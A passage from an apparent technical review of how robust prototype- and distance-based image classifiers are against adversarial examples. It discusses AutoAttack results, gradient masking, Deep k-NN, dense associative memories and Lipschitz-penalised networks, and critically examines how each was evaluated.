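Croce and Hein tested three of these networks when they introduced AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first as originally reported and then under AutoAttack and three of the attacks it combines. The "usual loss" is the softmax loss that most attacks try to increase. The last row is a network by Madry and colleagues, which has no class centres.

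| Network | Adversarial training | Reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, rescaled loss | Black-box | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | unclear | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | no | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Pang and colleagues | yes | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Madry and colleagues | yes | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

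The network by Mustafa and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 89.2% in this test. This matches none of the variants in their main results, so it is unclear whether the network was trained on adversarial images. Either way, it lost almost all of its robustness.

Without adversarial training, Pang and colleagues' centres gave no protection at this perturbation size, but did no measurable harm. In the original tests, targeted PGD, which aims for a particular wrong class, had already reduced the ordinary softmax network's accuracy to 1% or less.

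With adversarial training, the centre-based network did about as well as Madry and colleagues' much larger network. This doesn't show whether centres add anything to adversarial training, because Croce and Hein did not test Pang and colleagues' own softmax baseline. That baseline's deficit of 1.1 percentage points might have grown, vanished or reversed under AutoAttack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines 13 defences and warns against assuming that a defence and adversarial training will reinforce each other. Many of the combinations it examines were less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack that generates the training images is too weak against the defence, so the network never learns to resist strong perturbations.

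### How a distance-based loss can hide the gradient

In the table, Pang and colleagues' first network kept 89.5% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss, but 0% against the same kind of attack with a different loss. The network and the permitted perturbations were identical, so the difference is due to gradient masking.

Extreme scores can make the computer round the gradient to zero, and squared distances easily produce such scores. Suppose the scores in the running example are minus the squared distances, which are 25 for class A and 65 for class B. The probability of B is then about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer can still store. If all embeddings and prototypes become ten times larger, the gap between the scores grows from 40 to 4,000. The computer then rounds the probability of B to zero and the gradient becomes zero, although the boundary hasn't moved relative to the data.

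Something similar happens with Pang and colleagues' centres. The squared distance between two centres is about 222, so an image near its own centre scores near zero for the right class and around −200 for the others. Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the scores.

Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss based on a ratio. For a correctly classified image, the ratio is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. With scores of 0, −200 and −220, it is 200/220, or about 0.91. Multiplying all the scores by ten, or adding the same number to each, leaves the ratio unchanged, so extreme scores alone can no longer mask the gradient.

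Rounding was only part of the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the scores by a large constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They concluded that the attack needed a loss that better reflected how the network makes its decision, so they moved the features directly towards each wrong centre in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.031.

An attack can also move in the wrong direction even when its loss has a useful gradient. One of Pang and colleagues' attacks increased the distance between the features and the correct centre. In the running example, an input at (−1, 0) belongs to class A, and moving left takes it away from A's prototype at (0, 0) fastest. This also takes it away from B's prototype, so the attack can keep raising its loss forever without changing the label. An attack that reduces the distance to B's prototype moves the input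 right and reaches the boundary.

Pang and colleagues reported several attacks adapted to their defence, although Tramèr and colleagues write that they did not analyse any. One of these, a targeted attack that moves the features towards a wrong centre, left 26.6% accuracy. The later, successful attack by Tramèr and colleagues used essentially the same loss. One difference is that they tried every wrong class for each image, while a targeted attack in its basic form tries one.

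Both groups had also checked for gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues checked that multi-step attacks worked better than single-step ones, white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and that larger perturbations did more damage. Pang and colleagues ran a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. As they gave it more computation, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, approaching their white-box result. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

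These checks can detect some cases of masking, but passing them doesn't show that the best attack was strong. In Croce and Hein's test of Mustafa and colleagues' network, the black-box attack was also much weaker than the white-box ones, as it should be without masking. Even PGD with the usual loss, run for 100 steps with a step size it adjusted itself, reduced accuracy to 8.2%. The original figure was therefore too high largely because the original attacks were too weak, and hidden gradients may have played only a small part.

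*Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2022) presents a later defence that replaces the network's last layer with learned prototypes and trains without adversarial images. The loss pulls each embedding towards the nearest prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest prototype of every other class. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 31.6% accuracy under seven steps of PGD, compared with 6.4% for a prototype network like that of Yang and colleagues and 0.1% for an ordinary network.

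Fostiropoulos and Itti report 11.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for their network and zero for all the baselines, but they don't name the dataset. Training with prototypes may therefore provide a little robustness against a standard test, although the prototype baseline had none. An attack designed for this network could lower the 11.1%. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked against all 13 defences they studied, and they argue that this kind of testing can't be fully automated.

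### A real advantage under random noise

Gradient masking cannot inflate results for random noise, because the noise doesn't use gradients. This makes another of Pang and colleagues' experiments more informative than their attacks. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to CIFAR-10 photographs and compared networks of the same design:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
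|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 52.0% |
| Softmax with centre loss | 92.8% | 55.4% |
| Fixed centres, softmax over distances | 92.4% | 57.9% |
| Fixed centres, Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 92.7% | 69.3% |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss improved accuracy under noise by 17.3 percentage points over ordinary softmax training. The network labels most noisy photographs correctly but fails on practically all attacked ones, even though the noise has a typical length of 2.8 and an attack at 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

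The network in the third row has the same kind of fixed centres and also chooses the nearest one, but it trains with softmax over the distances. It gained only 5.9 points over ordinary softmax, so most of the improvement came from pulling the features close to their centres rather than from the distance-based decision rule. Adversarial training without any prototypes did better still under noise, but it lowered clean accuracy by about nine points.

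### Asking the neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) changes how a network makes predictions but not how it is trained. The method stores the representation of every training image at every layer, so the training images serve as prototypes. For a new image, it finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer and collects their labels. It then counts, for each class, how many neighbours have a different label.

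The method compares these counts with counts for a separate set of labelled images. Suppose that 30 neighbours disagree with the label "4", and 20% of the images in the separate set have at least 30 neighbours that disagree with their true label. The label "4" then gets a value of 0.2. The method chooses the class with the highest value and reports that value as the prediction's credibility, so that users can distrust predictions that the training data don't support.

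Papernot and McDaniel argue that an attacker would have to make an image resemble training images of the wrong class at every layer, including the early ones that respond to simple features such as edges. This should be hard to do without visibly changing the image. The method barely reduced accuracy on clean MNIST digits, from 99.2% for the network alone to 99.1%.

Attacking this classifier by gradient is difficult because a training image either is or isn't among the 75 nearest, so a small change to the input usually leaves the votes unchanged and their gradient is zero. Papernot and McDaniel therefore tested an attack that makes an image's first-layer representation resemble that of an image from another class, in the hope that the representations in later layers will also be similar. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the all-or-nothing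 votes with a smooth approximation, which gave their attack a usable gradient across all layers.

On MNIST, with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.2, the classifier kept 88.9% accuracy under the original attack but only 17.4% under the smooth one. In another test, where both attacks made changes with an average ℓ2 length of about 3.4, accuracy was 50.0% under the original attack and 0.6% under the smooth one. The classifier had seemed robust mostly because the original attack couldn't optimise against its votes.

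Under attack, average credibility fell from 0.66 on clean digits to 0.10 in the ℓ∞ test, but only to 0.38 in the test with changes of length 3.4. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that a threshold on credibility can't catch their attacks without rejecting many clean digits.

They did not attack the underlying network on its own, so their results don't show whether the neighbours helped a little, made no difference or made things worse. They did attack a classifier that compares raw pixels with its neighbours. The successful ℓ2 perturbations averaged 6.6, about three times as long as the 2.2 that sufficed for the deep version. The 6.6 probably reflects a weak attack more than a robust classifier, because Wang and colleagues, who did exact calculations for raw training images, found that perturbations of length 1.5 were enough for about half of all digits. The gap is therefore poor evidence that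 the embedding network made the neighbours easier to fool.

These results did not rule out combining nearest neighbours with deep representations. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, also from 2019, suggests that such a classifier can be fairly accurate and still keep the robustness that nearest neighbours may have on raw inputs. As the margin argument showed, this requires an embedding network that doesn't amplify small changes in the input too much.

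### When the attacker alters the examples

The attacks so far have changed only the image being classified. An attacker may also be able to change the prototypes in few-shot classifiers, which learn a new class from a handful of labelled examples and often use the average embedding of those examples as the prototype. If the examples come from the internet, an attacker may have altered some of them. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD can change the predictions of few-shot classifiers by altering either the new image or the examples, and that the changes to the examples can be too small for people to notice.

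A single bad example can move an average a long way. If five embeddings lie at 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 on a line, their prototype is at 2. Moving the last one from 3 to 53 moves the prototype to 12. The network and the image being classified haven't changed, but the image may now be closer to another class's prototype.

The remedy is a trimmed mean. The classifier measures the distance from the new image to each example of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. Suppose the distances to five examples of class A are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0. The trimmed average is 1.4. An attacker who can replace one example does the most damage by replacing the nearest with one very far away, which raises the trimmed average only to 1.67.

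If the distances for class B are 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.0, their trimmed average is 3.4, and replacing one example can lower it no further than 3.2. Since 1.67 is less than 3.2, the input is certain to be labelled A even if the attacker replaces one example in each class. This guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much they change those examples.

Lai and colleagues apply the idea to models such as CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. They combine the trimmed distances to the examples with distances to a text description of each class. In a test on small photographs with five classes and ten examples of each, clean accuracy was 98%, compared with 88% for FCert, an earlier method that uses trimmed distances without text. On a harder set of photographs, with up to three altered examples, certified accuracy was 92%, against 70% for FCert. Some of this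 advantage probably comes from the text, which the attacker in these tests can't alter.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the image being classified. Trimming also stops working once the attacker controls too many of the examples. For that case, Lai and colleagues have a version that assumes the changes to each example are small and uses randomized smoothing to limit how far they can move an embedding. With seven altered examples, its certified accuracy was 48%, while the methods they compared it with could certify nothing.

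## Changing only the decision rule

In Pang and colleagues' noise experiment, most of the benefit of class centres came from training and only a small part from the distance-based decision rule. To test what the rule contributes to robustness against attacks, researchers would need to change only the rule and keep the rest of the model fixed. Two studies come close to this test. Krotov and Hopfield turn feature matching into prototype matching by raising one exponent, and Wang replaces a network's linear last layer with distances to class centres. Both report better robustness, but neither shows that the rule itself is responsible.

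### Raising an exponent

An associative memory is a network that stores patterns and completes a pattern when it receives only part of it. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, used one to classify MNIST digits, treating the image as the known part of a pattern and the label as the missing part. Their network has 2,000 memories. Each consists of 784 numbers to compare with the pixels and ten votes, one for or against each digit. Training adjusts all of these numbers. The score of class k is approximately

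Σ_m v_mk × max(0, m · x)^(n−1)

where m · x is the overlap (inner product) between memory m and image x, v_mk is the memory's vote on class k, and n is the exponent.

With n = 2, the overlaps enter the sum unchanged, and the model is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. Suppose an image has an overlap of 10 with a memory that counts toward the label 4, and overlaps of 8 with two memories that count toward 9. The total is 16 for 9 and 10 for 4, so the label is 9. With n = 30, the network raises each overlap to the 29th power. The two weaker memories together then contribute 0.3% as much as the strongest one, so the label is 4.

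Krotov and Hopfield train a new network for each exponent n, so the memories change along with the decision rule. With a small n, most memories count as evidence for three to five different digits and look like strokes or patches that several digits share. With n = 30, most look like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% count as evidence for a single digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributes less than 90% as much as the strongest one. The error rate on clean digits stays between 1.4% and 1.8% across the exponents.

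A high exponent makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by slightly changing an image's overlap with many memories, but the scores are still sensitive to small changes. With n = 30, raising an overlap by 1% raises its contribution by 33%. If memories for two different digits have nearly the same overlap with an image, a small change can still switch the label. The margin formula doesn't apply directly to the overlap because the overlap is not a distance.

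The exponent can also be too high. In the 2018 journal version of their later paper, Krotov and Hopfield explain that the model becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier as n grows without limit. They compare this extreme to radial basis function networks, which they describe as resistant to attack but poor at generalising to new images. In the networks they tested, features and prototypes both contribute to the decision.

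### Transferring adversarial digits between networks

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), Krotov and Hopfield attacked networks with four different exponents. For each test digit, they found the network's second choice of label and changed the image step by step in the direction that favoured this label. They stopped one step after the label changed, then showed the altered images to all four networks. The table gives the error rates:

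| Network used to make the images | Tested on n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| n = 3 | 33.9% | 99.0% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| n = 20 | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.8% |
| n = 30 | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |
| Clean digits | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Images made with n = 2 fooled the n = 3 network about half the time but raised the n = 30 network's error rate only from 1.8% to 3.4%. A black-box attacker who prepared such images on an ordinary network would therefore have little success against the n = 30 network.

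An attacker with access to the n = 30 network itself succeeded almost every time. This is unsurprising because the attack could make changes of any size and continued until the label changed. The near-99% figures therefore can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. They do show that the network's gradients were good enough to guide the attack across the decision boundary.

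Robustness depends on how large a change it takes to fool each network, which Krotov and Hopfield don't report and the transfer results can't show. Suppose the boundary of the n = 2 network is 1 away from an image, and the attack stops just past it. The altered image will not fool the n = 30 network if that network's boundary is 2 away in the same direction. But it will also fail to fool the n = 30 network if that network's boundary is only 0.5 away in some other direction. In the second case the n = 30 network is easier to attack directly, although the table would look the same.

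The best evidence on the size of the changes is a set of example images. With n = 2 or 3, the digit at the boundary looks like the original with some faint speckle. With n = 30, it looks like two digits merged into one, or like the original with a ghost of another digit on top, much as GLVQ's adversarial images did. This suggests the n = 30 network needs larger and more meaningful changes. However, the attack follows the gradient towards one chosen label and doesn't search for the smallest change, so a better attack might find a less visible one. Krotov and Hopfield write that people would find the n = 30 images ambiguous, but they don't report testing this with people.

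They also started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as a digit. With n = 2, the result still looked like noise to a person, but the network's average confidence was 98.5%. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks gave these images a confidence of about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage in rejecting foreign inputs when they showed photographs to a network trained on digits.

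### More than the exponent

To test whether a higher exponent is enough for robustness, Krotov and Hopfield gave ordinary networks the same steep response to overlaps as dense associative memories. These networks withstood attacks better than ones with the usual response, but worse than the dense associative memories. Krotov and Hopfield conclude that other aspects of training matter too. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns against expecting every network with such a response to be robust.

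One possible reason is the training loss, which raises each output's error to the power 2m. In the 2016 paper, Krotov and Hopfield used m from 2 to 4 for small n but around 30 for n = 20 and n = 30. They explain that a large m concentrates training on the worst mistakes and pushes the boundary away from examples that are only just correct. If they used the same settings for the attacked networks, part of the advantage may come from this loss rather than from matching prototypes.

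Later work has mostly been theoretical. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, study a network that has to recover a hidden pattern of plus and minus ones from noisy examples. An attacker overwrites part of the network's starting pattern with entries from one of the stored examples, to make the network settle on that example. A successful attack does little harm if the examples are prototypes, meaning they closely resemble the hidden pattern, because the network still ends up with nearly the right pattern. If each example resembles the hidden pattern only faintly, the network ends up with a wrong one.

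For this second situation, Thériault and Tantari derive the largest share of entries that the attacker can overwrite without success:

a^(1/(n−1)) / (1 + a^(1/(n−1)))

Here a grows with the number of training examples. With n = 4, the network tolerates the loss of half the entries if a = 1 and two thirds if a = 8. Simulations with patterns of 1,024 entries agreed well with the formula. Random changes were much less effective than the attack, as expected from the earlier argument about noise.

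This is a reason to expect prototypes to help, but the model has only one hidden pattern, so it has no wrong class. An attacker who wants a 4 to be read as a 9 would move it towards a stored 9, and the classifier would make a mistake if it matched the input to that prototype. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that a fuller description of misclassification would need at least two patterns.

One guarantee for memory retrieval gets weaker as the exponent n rises. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, proves that under certain conditions a network restores a stored pattern even if an attacker keeps corrupting some of its entries. When the network stores few patterns, the attacker may corrupt about 1/(2n) of the entries per round of updates, which is 25% for n = 2 but only 1.7% for n = 30. The bound is conservative and concerns restoring a pattern, not labelling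 an image, so it doesn't contradict Krotov and Hopfield's results, but it doesn't support the idea that a higher exponent makes a network more robust. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still recommended studying how resistance to adversarial examples depends on the exponent. The obvious experiment would be to run a strong white-box attack on networks with different exponents, using the same limit on perturbation size for each.

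### Replacing the last layer with distances

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims to be the first to identify that changing only the decision rule can greatly affect robustness. The main example is a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial images. Wang compared a version with the usual linear last layer to one that chooses the class with the nearest centre. Very small ℓ∞ perturbations from APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack, made the linear version's accuracy collapse, while the nearest-centre version's accuracy stayed high.

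However, the nearest-centre rule is itself linear when each class has one centre, so the difference must come from training or from the attack. Pang and colleagues' centre-based network also looked robust until an attack used a different loss. A single APGD curve for an ordinarily trained network is therefore weak evidence of how robust that network is, unless it was also tested with the other attacks in AutoAttack.

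Wang's explanation is that linear scores are more sensitive to changes in the embedding. Suppose an attack changes the embedding z by e, and a class has the weight vector or centre w. The relative change of the linear score is

|e · w| / |z · w|

while the relative change of the distance is at most

‖e‖ / ‖z − w‖

In a space with many dimensions, an embedding is nearly perpendicular to most weight vectors, so z · w is close to zero and the first ratio is large. Wang measured these angles in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The angle averaged 67 degrees for the correct class and 90 degrees (with a standard deviation of 3 degrees) for the others.

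Shifting an embedding by a tenth of its length along a class's weight vector changes that class's score by about 25% if the class is correct, and by about 190% if it is a wrong class at 87 degrees to the embedding. A shift of the same size changes the distance to a centre by at most about 10%, at the angles Wang found in a network trained with distances. By this measure, linear layers are almost always more sensitive, and Wang concludes that they are also easier to attack.

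But the label depends on the gap between scores, not on the percentage by which one score changes. The 190% change is large only because the score started close to zero. If the two weight vectors have the same length, the score of the correct class can change by as much in absolute terms.

The running example shows that the percentages can differ even when two rules are identical. With the origin moved to the midpoint between the prototypes, the prototypes lie at (−5, 0) and (5, 0) and the input lies at (−2, 4). A linear layer that uses the prototypes as its weight vectors gives class A a score of 10 and class B a score of −10. The distances are 5 and 8.06, as before. If the input moves two units to the right, to (0, 4), both linear scores become zero, a change of 100%. Both distances become 6.40, a change of 28% for A and 21% for B. Both rules reach a tie at this point, and they agree on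 every other input.

The same example undermines the other half of Wang's argument, that less sensitive distances are worse at telling classes apart, because two rules that always give the same label are equally accurate. Wang acknowledges in the supplement that the analysis covers only individual scores and that the effect on the predicted label remains an open question.

### Prototypes mixed from several images

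Wang found plain distances too inaccurate when there are many classes, and therefore proposed Hybrid Prototype Mixing. The original linear layer first gives every image in a batch a provisional label, and the model averages the embeddings of images with the same label. A learned linear step then combines each batch average with a long-run average for the class, which the model gathered during training from correctly labelled images. The result is the class's prototype for that batch, and each image gets the label of the nearest prototype.

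This method's prototypes change with the images it is classifying, so it is not strictly a prototype classifier. An image's embedding is part of the batch average for its provisional class, so the linear layer can still influence the final label. The prediction may also depend on which other images are in the batch.

Wang added this method to networks that had already gone through adversarial training, including some of the most robust ones on RobustBench. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose in all 11 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 5.6 percentage points. These are five of them, with the original result before the arrow and the result with mixed prototypes after it:

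| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% → 91.9% | 74.1% → 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (weakest network tested) | 85.3% → 82.8% | 58.0% → 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6% → 73.6% | 42.7% → 43.1% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.5% → 78.0% | 58.3% → 60.6% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 72.8% → 68.4% | 48.1% → 49.6% |

The loss of accuracy on clean images varied between networks. The Swin-L network gained 2.3 points under attack and lost only half a point on clean images, while the ConvNeXt-T network gained 1.5 points and lost 4.4. The smallest gains are uncertain because Wang used only 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the test set, so a gain of 0.4 points amounts to ten images.

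### Attacking a model that changes its own prototypes

Standard attacks work poorly on this model. The provisional labels are all-or-nothing, like the votes in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, so the prototypes change abruptly when one of these labels switches. A gradient computed before the switch no longer points in a useful direction after it. In preliminary experiments, Wang found that a version using only batch averages seemed robust for this reason alone, but perturbations prepared against its linear layer defeated it.

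Wang therefore designed a separate test. One attack targets the original linear layer to try to change the provisional labels. Another targets a smoothed copy of the model that uses probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. Wang then tests the real model on the resulting images, and also runs the Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack.

This is much better than relying on the model's own gradients, but it still favours the mixed prototypes. Images made by attacking the original network's linear layer are a direct white-box attack on that network, but they reach the mixed version as transfers from a related model, so some will fail. Krotov and Hopfield's table shows how much weaker transferred images can be, although Wang's substitute models are far closer to their target.

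The scoring may make this worse. Wang defines the result as the lowest accuracy under a single attack, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each leave 76% of images correctly classified but succeed on entirely different images. Wang's result would be 76%, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 52% correctly classified. The difference matters most when attacks succeed on different images, which is more likely for a model whose output changes abruptly.

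To save computation, Wang also shortened the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang estimates that this raised the reported accuracies by about half a point compared with RobustBench. The original networks were tested with the same shortened attacks, so this is probably a minor concern unless the mixed version takes more steps to defeat.

### What happens without the mixing

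The ablation, in which Wang removed parts of the method one at a time, is more informative about distances than the main results. It uses the Swin-L network on ImageNet:

| Last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full mixed-prototype method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without the long-run class averages | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned mixing step | 78.2% | 58.8% |
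| Distance alone | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full method with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

On this network, classifying by distance alone lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points. Wang attributes this to the large number of classes, which are hard to tell apart by plain distance. But clean accuracy fell by only 2 points, and the classifier also became easier to attack on the photographs it got right. The share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from 74% with the original layer to 72% with distance alone.

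Distances mattered within the full method, since replacing them with inner products lowered robust accuracy from 60.6% to 55.3%. However, clean accuracy also fell by 4.9 points, so inner products may be a poor way to use prototypes that suit a distance rule. The comparison doesn't show that distances beat a well-trained linear layer.

The result in favour of plain distances comes from CIFAR-100, where replacing the linear layer of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 raised accuracy by 4.6 points under APGD with the usual loss. Wang reports no other attack for this comparison. With the full mixed method and the broader test, the same network gained only 0.8 points, from 38.6% to 39.4%. The two methods differ, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the 4.6 points would shrink under stronger attacks, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison with them.

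Extra training is another possible explanation for the main gains. Wang froze the existing networks and trained the new last layers on adversarial images, for one pass through the data on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The original networks apparently received no extra training, since Wang describes only testing them again. The training also used a loss published in 2024, so some of the improvement may have come from the loss and not from the prototypes. Consistent with this, the largest gain, 5.6 points, was for a network from 2022, developed before that loss was published.

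Giving the original linear layer the same extra training would test this explanation directly, and would take little computation because the embedding network stays frozen. Khan and colleagues come closer to this test by comparing three kinds of last layer on the same frozen features.

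## Limiting how far the network can stretch a small change

A margin between embeddings protects an image only if the embedding network doesn't stretch small changes too much. Khan and colleagues trained the network to stretch less, then put three different last layers on the same frozen features. Combining this training with a prototype layer worked best in most of their tests. However, their intended limit on stretching doesn't hold, and they attacked the prototype layer with a different loss from the other two, so the source of the advantage is unclear.

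### A penalty on noisy copies

For each training image x, Khan and colleagues make a copy y by adding Gaussian noise. They then compare the distance between the two images with the distance between their embeddings φ(x) and φ(y). The penalty is

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² ‖x − y‖²)

which is zero as long as the embedding moves at most L times as far as the image. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual softmax loss. The main experiments use L = 0.032 and λ = 10.

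On MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so a noisy copy is typically 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 away from its original. The embedding may move by up to 0.09 without a penalty. If it moves by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2² − 0.09² ≈ 0.03. Computing the penalty takes one extra pass through the network per batch, which is much less computation than adversarial training, which runs a multi-step attack on every image.

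A network can reduce the penalty by making all its embeddings smaller, which doesn't make the classifier harder to attack. Khan and colleagues report neither the margins nor the stretching of the unpenalised network, so readers can judge only from the attack results whether robustness improved.

### Three last layers on the same features

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers and 16 features for MNIST, and three layers and 64 features for colour photographs. Khan and colleagues use photographs from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which consists of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. Imagenette has only 9,469 training photographs, which they resized to 64 by 64 pixels.

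Khan and colleagues train the network for each dataset with a linear last layer, once with the penalty and once without, and then freeze it. They keep the linear layer as one classifier and fit two others, a linear SVM and GLVQ, to the frozen features. GLVQ has one prototype per class. Each prototype starts as a random training image, and training changes its pixels while the frozen network computes its embedding. The two versions of the network and three classifiers give six models per dataset. Each model is trained five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training images for testing.

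The penalty hardly affected clean accuracy on MNIST but lowered it on colour photographs. Each cell shows accuracy without the penalty and then with it:

| Last layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% → 98.4% | 79.0% → 76.3% | 73.2% → 65.2% |
| SVM | 98.3% → 98.5% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 78.1% → 68.4% |
| GLVQ | 97.8% → 98.1% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 76.4% → 67.2% |

Part of the loss on Imagenette may be due to training time. The penalised network learned more slowly, and every network got the same 50 passes through the data.

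### Results under three attacks

The penalty helped most clearly on MNIST. Under 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty had 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without it, including GLVQ, were close to zero. Under single-step FGSM, the penalised GLVQ had about 81% accuracy at the same size and 43% at 0.40.

This is still a modest result for MNIST. The 2020 version of GLVQ that compares raw pixels by ℓ∞ distance had a certified accuracy of about 80% at the larger perturbation size of 0.3. A shallow prototype classifier with the right distance is therefore much more robust to this kind of attack than the deep network combined with prototypes.

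These are the average ℓ2 sizes of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed:

| Data and last layer | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, GLVQ | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, GLVQ | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette, GLVQ | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty made no difference to GLVQ by this measure. A perturbation of length 0.194, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each pixel value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. On Imagenette, GLVQ's small improvement is within one standard deviation. The attack's results were also unstable there. The average for the unpenalised linear model moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs, a larger change than the penalty made to GLVQ.

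GLVQ with the penalty was the most accurate model on CIFAR-10 under both FGSM and PGD. On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best under PGD at perturbation sizes where accuracy was still substantial, and GLVQ with the penalty came second. GLVQ led under FGSM except at the smallest perturbations, though its accuracy fell to 10.8% at the largest size tested, 0.067.

It is unclear whether the penalty helped the other two last layers on colour photographs. Khan and colleagues write in their results that it clearly helped against small perturbations, but in their discussion that the improvement was confined to MNIST.

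### A mistake in the early attacks

The study extends a shorter conference paper that Khalid and Paaßen published the same year, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*. That paper compared only the linear layer and GLVQ, used only FGSM attacks, and set L to 1. GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust model on all three datasets.

But Khan and colleagues later found that the penalty is almost always zero when L is about 0.7 or more, because ordinary training already keeps the embeddings of noisy copies close enough to avoid it. They would not expect such a penalty to change the network, though they did not test this directly. So it is hard to see how the penalty could have made the networks in the conference paper more robust.

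A possible explanation is a mistake that Khan and colleagues made in preliminary experiments with L = 1 and warn other researchers about. They included the penalty in the loss that the attack is designed to increase. The attack was then partly directed at increasing the penalty, which has no effect on the label, so the model seemed much more robust than it was. They don't say whether the published conference results contain this mistake, so those results are weak evidence until someone finds out.

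### Why the penalty gives no guarantee

The guaranteed radius of e / L requires a network that never exceeds the limit L near the image. But the penalty only discourages larger stretching, and the trained networks often exceeded the limit even on the noisy copies used in training:

| Data | Copies over the limit, λ = 10 | Average stretch, λ = 10 | Copies over the limit, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
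| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 | 40% |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 | 13% |

Raising λ from 1 to 100 enforces the limit better but lowers clean accuracy by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness they report empirical, not certified.

The average stretch for random noise on MNIST is below the target of 0.032, but the largest stretch, which an attacker can exploit, must be well above it. The network turns 784 pixels into 16 features. If it is roughly linear over the length of the noise, at most 16 independent directions affect the features, and random noise typically has only √(16/784) = 1/7 of its length in those directions. The largest stretch must therefore be at least about seven times the average, or 0.20, which is six times the target. It could be up to 28 times the average if only one direction affected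 the features. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a largest stretch of at least 0.56, or about 17 times the target.

Researchers can measure the largest stretch at a given image by computing how each feature changes with each pixel. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* did this for the first thousand MNIST test images. The largest stretch averaged 26.2 for an ordinary network and 1.8 for an adversarially trained one. Comparing these figures with the margins in the same embedding would show whether a training method has improved robustness. The comparison wouldn't guarantee robustness, because the stretch could be larger a short distance from the image.

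### Does the last layer matter most?

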